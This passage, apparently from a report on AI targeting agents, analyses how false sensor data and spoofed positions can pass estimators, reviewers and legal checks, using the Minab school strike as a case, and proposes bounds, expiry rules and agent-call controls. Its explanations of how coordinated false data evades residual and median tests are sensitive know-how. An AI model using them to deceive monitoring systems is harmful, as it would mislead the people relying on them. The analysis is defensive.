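A better defence is to test a run of readings together. Errors in genuine readings fall on both sides of the prediction and largely cancel out. If σ is 50 metres on each axis, the average error of 25 independent readings should have a standard deviation of only 10 metres. If the software raises an alarm when this average exceeds 30 metres on one axis, a false source could shift the track by at most about 225 metres along that axis over those 25 updates without triggering it, compared with about 1,140 metres under the gate alone.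 A turning ship also produces errors on one side, so an alarm justifies a closer look but doesn't prove deception.

Simulated drone flights support this approach. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) slowly shifted the satellite positions that drones received. The autopilot's built-in alarms did not go off, but a monitor that examined the whole sequence of prediction errors detected the shift in all 20 attacked flights at each speed they tried. The monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack, but ten flights are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

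### When several sensors report the same ship

Comparing sensors with one another can reveal an error present from the start of the track. A simple method is to take the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. Suppose three accurate sensors place a ship 41.9, 42.0 and 42.1 kilometres from the western edge of the coastal box, and two false reports both give 50. The median is 42.1 kilometres, while the average is 45.2, which is wrong by more than three kilometres.

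If at most two of five readings are false, the median always stays within the range of the genuine ones. For the median to be higher than every genuine reading, it and the two readings above it would all have to be false, which makes three. The same argument rules out a median lower than every genuine reading, and it also applies to the north-south position.

Three false readings are enough to make the median wrong, and a single cause can produce all three. A drone or patrol boat locates a ship by measuring the ship's position relative to its own, then adding its own position, which it usually gets from satellite navigation.

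| Report of the ship's position | Depends on satellite navigation |
|---|---|
| Radar at a surveyed site on the coast | no |
| Camera on a fixed mast | no |
| Drone camera | yes, through the drone's receiver |
| Patrol boat's radar | yes, through the boat's receiver |
| Ship's own broadcast | yes, through the ship's receiver |

If interference across the area shifts all three receivers' positions eight kilometres east, the median shifts with them, and the correct readings from the two fixed sensors look like outliers.

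Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the general limit. They ask when an estimator can recover the true state of a system, such as a ship's position and speed, from readings over time when up to q sensors may report anything at all:

```
the estimator can correct q false sensors
   if and only if
any two different states would give different readings at more than 2q sensors
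```

An estimator can correct false sensors only if they make up less than half of the total. If two of four sensors report 42 kilometres and the other two report 50, accepting either value means that exactly two sensors are false, so no calculation can show which value is correct. An estimator can correct two false sensors out of five, but only one out of four, the same number as with three.

The condition counts only sensors whose readings would change with the value being tested. If two of the five sensors measure only the ship's north-south position, three remain to test its east-west position, and the estimator can tolerate one false sensor among them. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of attacked sensors stays the same during the estimate. Their basic result leaves out ordinary noise, though later work has extended it.

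Detecting false data takes fewer honest sensors than correcting it. If all five sensors measure the position and noise is negligible, one honest sensor is enough to make the readings disagree. The defender then knows that something is wrong, but not which position to believe.

These methods can work very well when fewer than half the sensors are under attack. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) presents an estimator for power grids whose accuracy does not depend on how large the false readings are. The estimator also requires a limit on the time between readings. Once half or more of the sensors are attacked, a better algorithm can't help. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) describes correct reconstruction of the state as impossible in that case.

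*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, warns that a safety guarantee built on such an estimate can fail abruptly. In the five-sensor example, two false readings moved the median by 100 metres, and a third moved it by nearly eight kilometres. An assessor who tests only one or two false sensors would see no sign of that jump.

### False readings that agree with one another

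Many monitoring systems estimate the state that best fits all the readings, then calculate each reading's residual, which is the difference between the reading and the value that state predicts. Large residuals suggest that some readings are bad.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test has a blind spot. In their model the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, H describes what each meter should read in a given state, and e is noise. Let x̂ be the estimate. If the false values added to the readings equal Hc, exactly the change that a real change of state c would have caused, the estimate moves by c and the residual is:

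```
(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂
```

Comparing sensors with one another does not reveal an error that shifts all their readings equally, because subtracting the average from each reading removes the shift. If three sensors place a ship 41.9, 42.0 and 42.1 kilometres east of a reference point, the average is 42.0 and the residuals are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. If false data adds eight kilometres to each reading, the average becomes 50.0 and the residuals stay the same. A ship that really was at 50 kilometres would have produced the same readings, so a stricter threshold on the residuals would reject true readings just as often as false ones.

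The adversary has to falsify every reading that a real change would have affected, so a single uncompromised sensor can expose the falsification. If only the 41.9 and 42.0 readings are falsified, the average becomes 47.3 and the residuals are 2.6, 2.7 and −5.2 kilometres. The test raises an alarm, but the largest residual belongs to the uncompromised sensor. Some older methods remove the reading with the largest residual and recalculate. Here that would discard the only true reading and leave two that agree almost perfectly on the false position. Liu and colleagues note that engineers already knew of this weakness in cases where several bad readings are correlated.

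They also say that the attack is hard to carry out, because the attacker needs up-to-date knowledge of the grid's layout and has to alter meters that often stand in guarded substations. Their simulations use a simplified model of power flow, so the effect on a large real grid may be smaller. An adversary may find it easier to interfere with navigation signals over the coastal box, because one source of interference can shift several reports at once without access to any of the sensors.

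Later researchers turned the result into advice for defenders, including a lower bound on how many meters a grid operator has to protect. For a ship, the protected sensors must together measure both coordinates, because protecting only a sensor that measures north-south position leaves the east-west position open to false data.

Residuals also can't show that the scene itself is false. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) finds that tests which compare readings from a single moment cannot detect attacks that change how the physical system behaves, such as the theft of water from a reservoir. Decoys similarly defeat comparison because every camera records the same dummy.

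### Experiments on false sensors

Recent experiments mostly use simulated drones and road traffic, and none tests a targeting agent. But they show how well these methods work when the sources are imperfect.

Park and Yoo studied drones that check their satellite-derived positions against measured distances between the drones. If one drone's position is false, the distances no longer match, but they still match if interference moves every drone's position by the same amount. An existing detector of this kind flagged only one of 60 attacked runs, or 1.7%, although its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of runs without an attack.

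Some of the drones then had an independent position, for example from a camera that could see landmarks at known places. One such reference is enough to detect a common shift. With three or more unfalsified references that aren't in a straight line, the swarm can work out where every drone is. In simulated flights of eight drones, four had their own reference. The false signal pushed the swarm about 10.1 metres off, and the method located the four drones without a reference to within 0.39 metres.

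References can also be false. The position error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of them were false and 2.27 metres when half were, as the theory would suggest. When the references' errors were correlated, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17% at a co-failure level of only 10%. A defender who counts references without checking whether they can fail together would badly overestimate the protection.

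Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, gave each source a trust score that changes with its record. Their simulation has four groups of sensors, on vehicles and roadside posts, watching a busy junction. The software works out what each group should be able to see past the buildings and cars. A group loses trust if it reports an object that others should see but don't, or misses one that it should see. A lower trust score reduces the gain on the group's readings, which sets how far they move a track. In the simplest version, the score multiplies the gain, so a source with a score of 0.5 and a normal gain of 0.3 moves a track by 0.15 of the difference between its reading and the track's current estimate.

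When one of the four groups reported invented objects, the trust scores removed 94% of the error that the attack had added. When two of the four did, the scores reduced the error by 76% on average. The rule that fewer than half may be false covers the worst case, in which the false sources agree with one another, whereas in this test each source's invented objects wandered at random. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to catch, and that the method can't judge an object that only one source can see, which is common far out at sea.

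*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) provides some evidence from real equipment, using satellite-navigation data recorded by a smartphone during spoofing trials. After detecting the attack and excluding the false signals, its method recovered positions with a median error of 75 metres. In a separate test that also falsified the phone's network-based position, most errors were below 33 metres. Phones are normally accurate to about 10 to 50 metres, so this is a good recovery, but a 75-metre error is more acceptable for pointing a camera than for aiming a weapon.

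A system can also refuse to combine sources that disagree. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a design for coordinating drones and ground vehicles that prevents outdated or conflicting evidence from being fused and makes each mission traceable to the observations behind it. The coastal-box agent could apply a similar rule to nominations, but an adversary could then keep a missile boat from being nominated by introducing a false report that conflicts with a true one.

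A gentler option is to show how much each source affects the estimate. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) calculates the same quantity with different sensors switched off. If leaving out a ship's own broadcast moves its estimated position by eight kilometres, the nomination should include that difference.

### Identity reports

Identities have no distances to average, so defenders need a different method. Bayes' rule combines reports by how much more often each one occurs for hostile ships than for other ships. This number is the report's likelihood ratio. The rule uses odds, the probability that the ship is hostile divided by the probability that it isn't:

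```
odds after = odds before × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2
```

Suppose 5% of the ships in the box are hostile, so the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If 90% of hostile ships and 9% of others are reported as hostile, each independent report of "hostile" multiplies the odds by 10. Two such reports raise the odds to about 5.3, a probability of 84%. If the second report merely repeats the first, perhaps because both rest on the same transponder reply, the odds stay at about 0.53, a probability of 35%.

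An adversary might also have written the report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the adversary controls it and makes it say "hostile" whatever the ship is. The report then says "hostile" this often:

```
hostile ships:   0.2 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92
other ships:     0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.272
ratio:           0.92 / 0.272 ≈ 3.4
```

A 20% chance of control cuts the ratio from 10 to 3.4. Even a perfect sensor's ratio could not exceed 1/0.2, or 5. The table shows the effect on two reports of "hostile".

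| Two reports of "hostile" | Combined ratio | Probability that the ship is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and honest | 100 | 84% |
| Honest, but from one source | 10 | 35% |
| 20% chance of control, separate for each report | 11.4 | 38% |
| 20% chance that one adversary controls both | 4.1 | 18% |

In the last case, a third report of "hostile" lowers the probability slightly, to 17%. Sensors that haven't been compromised miss a hostile ship one time in ten, so they don't always agree, whereas an adversary can make every report the same. Perfect agreement among many reports is therefore weak evidence that one adversary produced them all.

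The same calculation applies when an adversary tries to make a hostile ship appear neutral, its more likely aim in the coastal box. If a suspicious vessel has an even chance of being hostile, an honest report of "neutral" lowers that probability to 10%. If there is a 20% chance that the adversary has set the report to "neutral", the probability falls only to 23%, and most commanders would keep watching the ship.

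Nobody has measured the chance that an adversary controls a report, and 20% is only an illustration. An analyst still has to choose a number, because leaving it out amounts to choosing zero. The agent also needs the separate reports. If the feed delivers only the word "hostile", the agent can't tell whether one report or five produced it.

### Schedules and good records

A defender can test an intercepted schedule by checking whether the events it lists happen. If it lists a missile boat as refuelling at noon and sailing at three, the defender can use a camera to check the refuelling before anyone acts on the sailing time. This test is useful only if the event would be unlikely if the schedule were false. If the boat refuels at noon every day, seeing it do so is not evidence that the schedule is real.

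The enemy's staff can also make their own predictions come true. They know when their boats will sail, and they can send a fuel truck to the pier to support a false story. A correct prediction shows that its author knew the plans, and the enemy's staff always know them.

Simple odds show why the double agent Garbo's true reports made his false ones credible. Of three kinds of source, a careless one is right half the time, an honest one is always right, and a planted one is right until the report that matters. The careless source has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten reports right in a row, so ten correct reports almost rule it out. The honest and planted sources both get all ten right, so the record doesn't distinguish them. If the odds between them were nine to one before the first report, they are still nine to one after the tenth.

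Garbo would have had a high trust score under a system like the one in the traffic simulation. Such scores work when a source keeps sending false data and others can see the same scene, because the software has time to detect the mismatch. They offer little protection against a source that needs to deceive only once.

Defenders can ask how much the adversary lost by supplying the true reports. An adversary loses a lot by giving away a schedule that lets a force intercept a valuable cargo, but almost nothing if the schedule arrives an hour too late to use. Reports that do the adversary more harm are better evidence of an honest source, though an adversary may still accept a large loss for a larger gain. A commander can also limit how much trust is based on a source's record, for instance by requiring a second source for the time of a strike however often the first has been right.

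### One source the adversary does not control

Every test in this section needs at least one source that measures the quantity in question and that the adversary does not control. If the adversary controls all such sources, the false values can agree with one another, follow a plausible course and match the predicted events. The defender needs more than one uncompromised source to recover the true value, unless the defender knows in advance which source is uncompromised.

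The defender also has to know which sources share an origin. The tests alone can't establish this, because two sources that agree may have the same error or may both be right. The defender has to learn it from how the sources work, including where each sensor gets its position and time, whose broadcasts a commercial feed repeats, and which analysts read the same intercept. For a finished track, the deployer would have to ask the feed's owner.

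In the coastal-box plan, a check can falsely confirm a position if it shares the original reading's source of error. Line 4 already sends a drone to photograph each hostile track, and a developer could add a line that nominates the position only if the image shows a ship. Suppose interference makes every satellite receiver in the area read eight kilometres too far east, and the track comes from the ship's own broadcast. The agent sends the drone to the false position. Because the drone's receiver has the same error, the drone is directly above the ship when it reports reaching that position, eight kilometres to the east. The image shows the ship, so the agent nominates the false position. If the image also showed a mapped landmark, such as a headland or a lighthouse, software could compare the image with the map and find the error.

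## Target verification and human approval

Armed forces checked targets long before agents began to nominate them. A nomination from the coastal box would go through the same checks as one that staff had typed up, with a person's approval at the end. Each check compares the nomination with another source, so a false value gets through if that source has the same error.

### The checks in order

American procedures are the best documented, but the Pentagon didn't publish its April 2026 revision of joint targeting doctrine, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the 2018 edition is the latest public one. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) lists the six phases of the targeting cycle. Most checks on a data value occur in the second phase, target development, when staff must confirm that an object is a lawful target and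 that the data about it is current.

Staff measure the target's coordinates precisely, a step the military calls mensuration. An analyst finds the object in an image and matches the point with reference images whose ground positions surveyors have established. The result can be accurate to a few metres. This would expose the track that is eight kilometres off, because the analyst would look for a ship at that point and see only water. But a ship may have moved since the image was taken, so the method works best on fixed targets. It also can't show what a building is used for.

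Positive identification is a judgement, made with reasonable certainty, that the object matches its description in the target nomination and that attacking it is lawful. This check would catch a fishing boat wrongly marked as hostile, and might catch a decoy. Analysts base the judgement on images, intercepted signals and reports from people, so its reliability depends on how independent those sources are of one another.

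The no-strike list contains places that the law of war protects, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Checking a nominated target against the list would catch a false position that fell on a listed hospital. The list mostly covers fixed places, so it wouldn't protect a ferry. In the American system, the list also draws on the intelligence database that holds many of the target records, so one wrong entry can make a building a target and keep it off the no-strike list.

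*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the public guide to estimating civilian harm. Staff work out how far the weapon's effects reach, look for civilian buildings within that distance, and consider a different weapon or angle of attack. If civilians may still die, staff estimate how many from tables of the number of people normally in each type of building by day and by night. These steps can expose a false position if the surroundings there look wrong for the target. However, a false time would lead staff to the wrong column of the table, and a school recorded as a barracks would get the figure for a barracks.

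When someone passes coordinates to an aircrew by voice, the crew reads them back. This exposes a misheard or mistyped digit, but if the sender had the wrong coordinates, the read-back still matches because it only repeats the sender's message. The check gives even less protection when software sends the coordinates, because a read-back between two computers nearly always matches.

The last check is approval by a commander, who receives legal advice and relies mainly on the file from the earlier checks. Just Security notes that American forces place a military lawyer at each level of the process. It adds that a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have revealed the error that led to the system's worst recent failure.

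### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The false information behind the strike came from the American military's own records, and no public account suggests that an adversary planted it.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes commercial satellite images that show the dividing walls finished by 2017 and brightly painted walls beside a football pitch in 2018. The Defense Intelligence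 Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the American commands, still listed the building as part of the base.

At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. A correction therefore existed for about seven years in a system that the targeting process did not use.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That finding is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised them. A rule against old images would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

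American officials said the air strikes began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Sources disagree on whether two or three missiles struck the site. Just Security reports that the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and began calling their parents, and that the second missile hit that room.

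The reported death toll has changed too:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | at least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor, later | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Los Angeles Times, September | more than 150, including at least 123 children |

The first figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the second from *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* in Gulf News, and the third from *Do not forget Minab* in the Iranian outlet Tehran Times. There is no final count, but the later figures are close to one another.

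### What the investigations found

According to Human Rights Watch, the New York Times reported on 11 March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. The full Pentagon investigation also began in March. In September, unnamed officials involved in that investigation told Bloomberg about a series of missed chances, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. They cited outdated intelligence, a rushed planning schedule, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI.

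The Pentagon has not released the report on the Iran school strike, although the investigation had reportedly been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release it.

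The main published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It found that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by accident during an attack on the base. If so, the coordinates were accurate but the building was misidentified, and more precise measurement would not have prevented the strike.

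The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports a different account of the intelligence. The mission found that the United States relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both this finding and the account of an outdated DIA record could be true, but the two errors call for different checks. A recent satellite image could show that the building had become a school, but probably not whether a particular man was inside. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report. The Pentagon's report could resolve the difference between the accounts if it includes the targeting file.

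### The dispute over AI

In the spring, officials said an AI tool was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Just Security. But the officials who spoke in September said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, the targeting platform described earlier, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

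Both sides may be right. No one has shown that Maven created the school's military classification, but the building entered the system with that old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Just Security suggests that a tool of this kind may have "laundered" the old error by making it look like the product of analysis. This can happen without a software fault if staff believe the software has checked something it hasn't.

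Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that Maven had no such check in February, or only a weaker one. The function's value will depend on whether it uses sources that the original record didn't, such as the 2019 analyst's notes.

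Speed also mattered. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review includes mapping the civilian surroundings, which could have brought in a source other than the DIA record. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have saved the school.

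### Belgrade and Kandahar

American forces had made a similar mistake on 7 May 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. In July, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that an officer had estimated the arms agency's location from street numbers, a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The target review should have shown that the building was the embassy, but the databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

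On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American air controller was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position. The battery ran out, and after he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own position instead of the target's. He did not notice and passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The Washington Post reported the cause in March 2002.

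The coordinates near Kandahar were recent and came from an honest sender with a working receiver, but they accurately gave the location of the wrong thing.

| Check | Belgrade, 1999 | Kandahar, 2001 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise measurement | misses it, as the chosen building was at that point | catches it if the analyst looks for the Taliban position there | misses it, as the chosen building was at that point |
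| Positive identification | catches it if someone knows either building | catches it if someone observes the point | catches it if someone recognises the school in an image |
| No-strike list | misses it, as the embassy had its old address | misses it, as the list doesn't cover troops | misses it if the list draws on the same record |
| Estimate of civilian harm | counts the wrong kind of building | has no civilian building to count | leaves out the pupils |
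| Read-back | misses it | misses it | misses it |

Positive identification could have stopped all three strikes, but only if someone had consulted a source outside the nomination. Near Kandahar, checking the target against the controller's own position would have been enough, and software can easily reject a target at the same location as the person requesting the strike. At Minab, someone would have had to look at the building again, which is harder to automate but was possible years before the strike.

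### What an approver can test

An approver who sees only the agent's display has no way to distinguish a false value from a true one that would look the same. For such values:

```
P(approve | value is false) = P(approve | value is true)
```

Reviewers who rely on the same false data as the agent can't tell the resulting false nominations from true ones, so if they approve 95% of true nominations, they also approve 95% of the false ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nominations are false. The reviewers would approve nine or ten of them and reject about 50 true ones. Stricter review wouldn't lower the share of approved nominations that are false, because it would reject true and false nominations at the same rate. If the reviewers also consulted a separate source that exposed nine out of ten false values, they would approve only about one false nomination.

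Some false values look wrong on the display. A reviewer who knows the coast may notice that a missile boat is shown in water too shallow for it. The reviewer's knowledge then serves as a separate source to check the data against, which is an advantage of having an experienced person in the job.

In the coastal box, the file contains the image from line 4 of the plan, but the agent never compares that image with the track. If only the track is wrong, the drone photographs empty water eight kilometres from the ship. An analyst who opens the image should reject the nomination, which adds a check that the plan lacks. This check doesn't help if the drone's receiver has the same error as the track, unless the analyst also compares the image with a landmark or a coastal radar. In the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, officials prevented the operation by asking how the report had been produced,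 information that the report didn't include.

### Experiments on reliance

People don't always use a separate source properly, even when they have one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors could have checked the advice against the description of each patient. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

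*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion after their first answer, and they could change their minds. The robot's advice was random, but most participants who heard it disagree reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. A common suggestion for preventing over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, but that wasn't enough in this experiment.

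The participants were not soldiers, and they could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. A reviewer with a clear image should do better, but an analyst who has a few minutes to judge a blurred shape may have little more to go on than they did.

The effort required to reject a suggestion also affects how well people review it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If rejecting a target means filling in a form but approving it takes one click, a commander should expect staff to approve more wrong targets. None of the three experiments tested trained targeting staff, so their results don't give an error rate for military approvals.

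### Fourteen minutes

The time available for each nomination limits what a reviewer can consult. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 nominations a day and ten reviewers are always on duty, which takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts:

```
10 reviewers × 1,440 minutes / 1,000 nominations = 14.4 minutes each
```

This leaves no time for breaks, handovers or discussion. Fourteen minutes is enough to read a file and compare it with a recent image, if someone has already found one. But if new images have to be ordered, 1,000 of them at ten minutes of camera time each would keep seven cameras busy around the clock.

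If a proper check against separate sources takes an hour, the ten reviewers can complete 240 of the 1,000 nominations a day. They could instead spend an hour on each of the 150 most dangerous nominations and about six minutes on each of the other 850. That is probably a better use of their time, but they would have to choose the 150 without relying on the values they doubt, because a school wrongly recorded as a naval building would look like a low-risk target.

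American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. The comparison is loose because staff had prepared target lists beforehand, but the extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check the targets again. The Minab record had been wrong for about a decade, and the officials said the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets.

### The legal duty to verify

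Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or pause the attack once they learn that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Just Security and Human Rights Watch treat these duties as customary law that binds it anyway.

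"Feasible" depends on the time, resources and circumstances, so the duty concerns effort rather than results. A staff that checked every available source might have met it even if an excellent decoy fooled them. The Minab strike is harder to defend because the target was a fixed building that commercial satellites could photograph, and the school had operated openly for years. Just Security calls a strike based on such old data "difficult to reconcile" with the duty. A commander could answer that the pace of the campaign left no time to check, but that defence is weaker here because the attacker chose the pace.

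Whether the failure was also a crime depends on the mental state required. Just Security, writing before the UN report, applied the International Criminal Court's standard of intent and knowledge and thought the known facts fell well short of it. The UN mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. An approver who knows the data is old and approves anyway faces more legal risk under a recklessness standard than under the Court's.

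Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, contains American policy on machines that are deceived. The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It warned that such failures could lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures.

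The directive excludes software that only recommends targets. It therefore applies if a spoofed position misleads an autonomous missile, but not if the coastal-box agent passes the same position to a commander in a nomination. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

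### Whether humans decide

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June, in the story NDTV carried, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The unpublished doctrine of April 2026 describes this arrangement as current practice, but also describes an expected shift to systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The human would then have to notice a false value and intervene before the strike, whereas a strike that requires approval does not go ahead if the human does nothing.

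Human Rights Watch argues that no targeting decision should rest solely on an automated recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, in the policy memo discussed at the start, that the system shapes the choice before a person sees it. The Pentagon's statement doesn't resolve either objection, because a person can make the final decision and still base it entirely on the file the system produced.

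The Minab strike supports the critics on this point. Nobody has claimed that Maven launched the missiles by itself, and the site went through the usual stages of review. The reviewers could have rejected it, but as far as the public accounts show, none of them compared the old label with a recent picture of the building.

The Pentagon could better support its claim by recording which sources reviewers consult and how often they reject a nomination. During exercises, it could also insert nominations known to be false and count how many pass review. An approval rate alone would be weak evidence, since a staff that approves 99% of its nominations may have excellent data or may not be checking it.

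## Limiting the harm from a false value that passes every check

Some false values will pass every comparison and every reviewer. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, concedes that a check at execution can't guarantee semantic accuracy unless it also interprets the call's meaning. A defender can still decide in advance where, when and how often the agent may act on a reported position, even without knowing whether it is true.

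The worst-case loss W, the largest loss that any admissible value can cause, can be used to compare such measures. Suppose again that a strike follows every nomination in the coastal box, with a damage score of 1 for empty water, 200 for a ferry and 1,000 for a hospital. The example now also includes a fishing boat, which scores 50. If an adversary can choose any position in the box and make any vessel appear hostile, W is 1,000 per strike before any measure is applied.

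### Bounds on place and time

An operator who knows the coast could draw a smaller area of open water, at least two kilometres from shore, and allow nominations only there. No admissible position now falls on the hospital, so W drops to 200, for the ferry. If the ferry stops running at ten at night, the operator can also restrict strikes to the hours between eleven and five:

```
allow nominate(position, identity, time)  only if
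    position is inside OPEN_WATER  and  time is between 23:00 and 05:00
```

W is now 50 for a fishing boat that works at night. The drawback is that the agent can no longer nominate a real missile boat that is in harbour or one that sails at noon.

The agent must not be able to loosen these bounds itself. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model propose changes to the rules on an agent's tool calls, while ordinary software determines whether each change permits anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, and those that widen them need approval. On the AgentDojo office tasks, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. Those attacks were injected instructions, so the figures don't measure protection against a false position inside `OPEN_WATER`, which breaks no rule.

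The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy sets a similar rule for weapons, which must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the area limit was added that year to a directive that had originally limited only time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still listed both limits in March, before the White House ordered a revision.

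No binding international rule sets such limits. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Such an instrument would probably not cover an agent that only nominates targets, so the agent will have limits only if its deployer chooses to set them.

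A bound is also only as accurate as the map used to draw it. At Minab, an officer working from the old intelligence record would have included the school in the naval base.

### Expiry and a second reading

A missile boat at 20 knots travels about 617 metres a minute. If the operator wants the nominated position to be within a kilometre of the boat, a reading expires after about 97 seconds. The agent then has to read the track again before anyone acts on the position.

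The simplest rule is to cancel a nomination if anything about its track has changed, but this would cancel far too many. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules of this kind for agents that manage computer systems. The researchers changed a record between the agent's decision and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

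| Rule at the moment of action | Harmless changes that stopped the action |
|---|---|
| Stop if anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Stop if this record has changed | 80% |
| Test the conditions for the action again | 0% |

All three rules prevented every unsafe action in the main scripted tests. The third rule failed on all five extra hazards that lay outside its written conditions, so somebody has to think of each condition beforehand. For the coastal box, the conditions might be that the track is still hostile, in open water and moving in a way a boat could. The first two rules would be useless there because a track feed may update every ten seconds.

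Zheng and colleagues' third rule worked because it had access to a database that held the true state. The coastal-box agent has access only to the feed, so if an adversary keeps the deception going, the false value passes the second reading too and W stays at 50. Expiry helps against short deceptions. The median spoofing episode that Raymaker and colleagues measured at sea lasted 40 minutes, so more than half of such episodes would end before a second reading taken an hour after the first.

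Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should keep the time of each reading. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that a language model wrote into its request, unsafe actions got through in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when software kept the number. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had just read.

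### A budget for nominations

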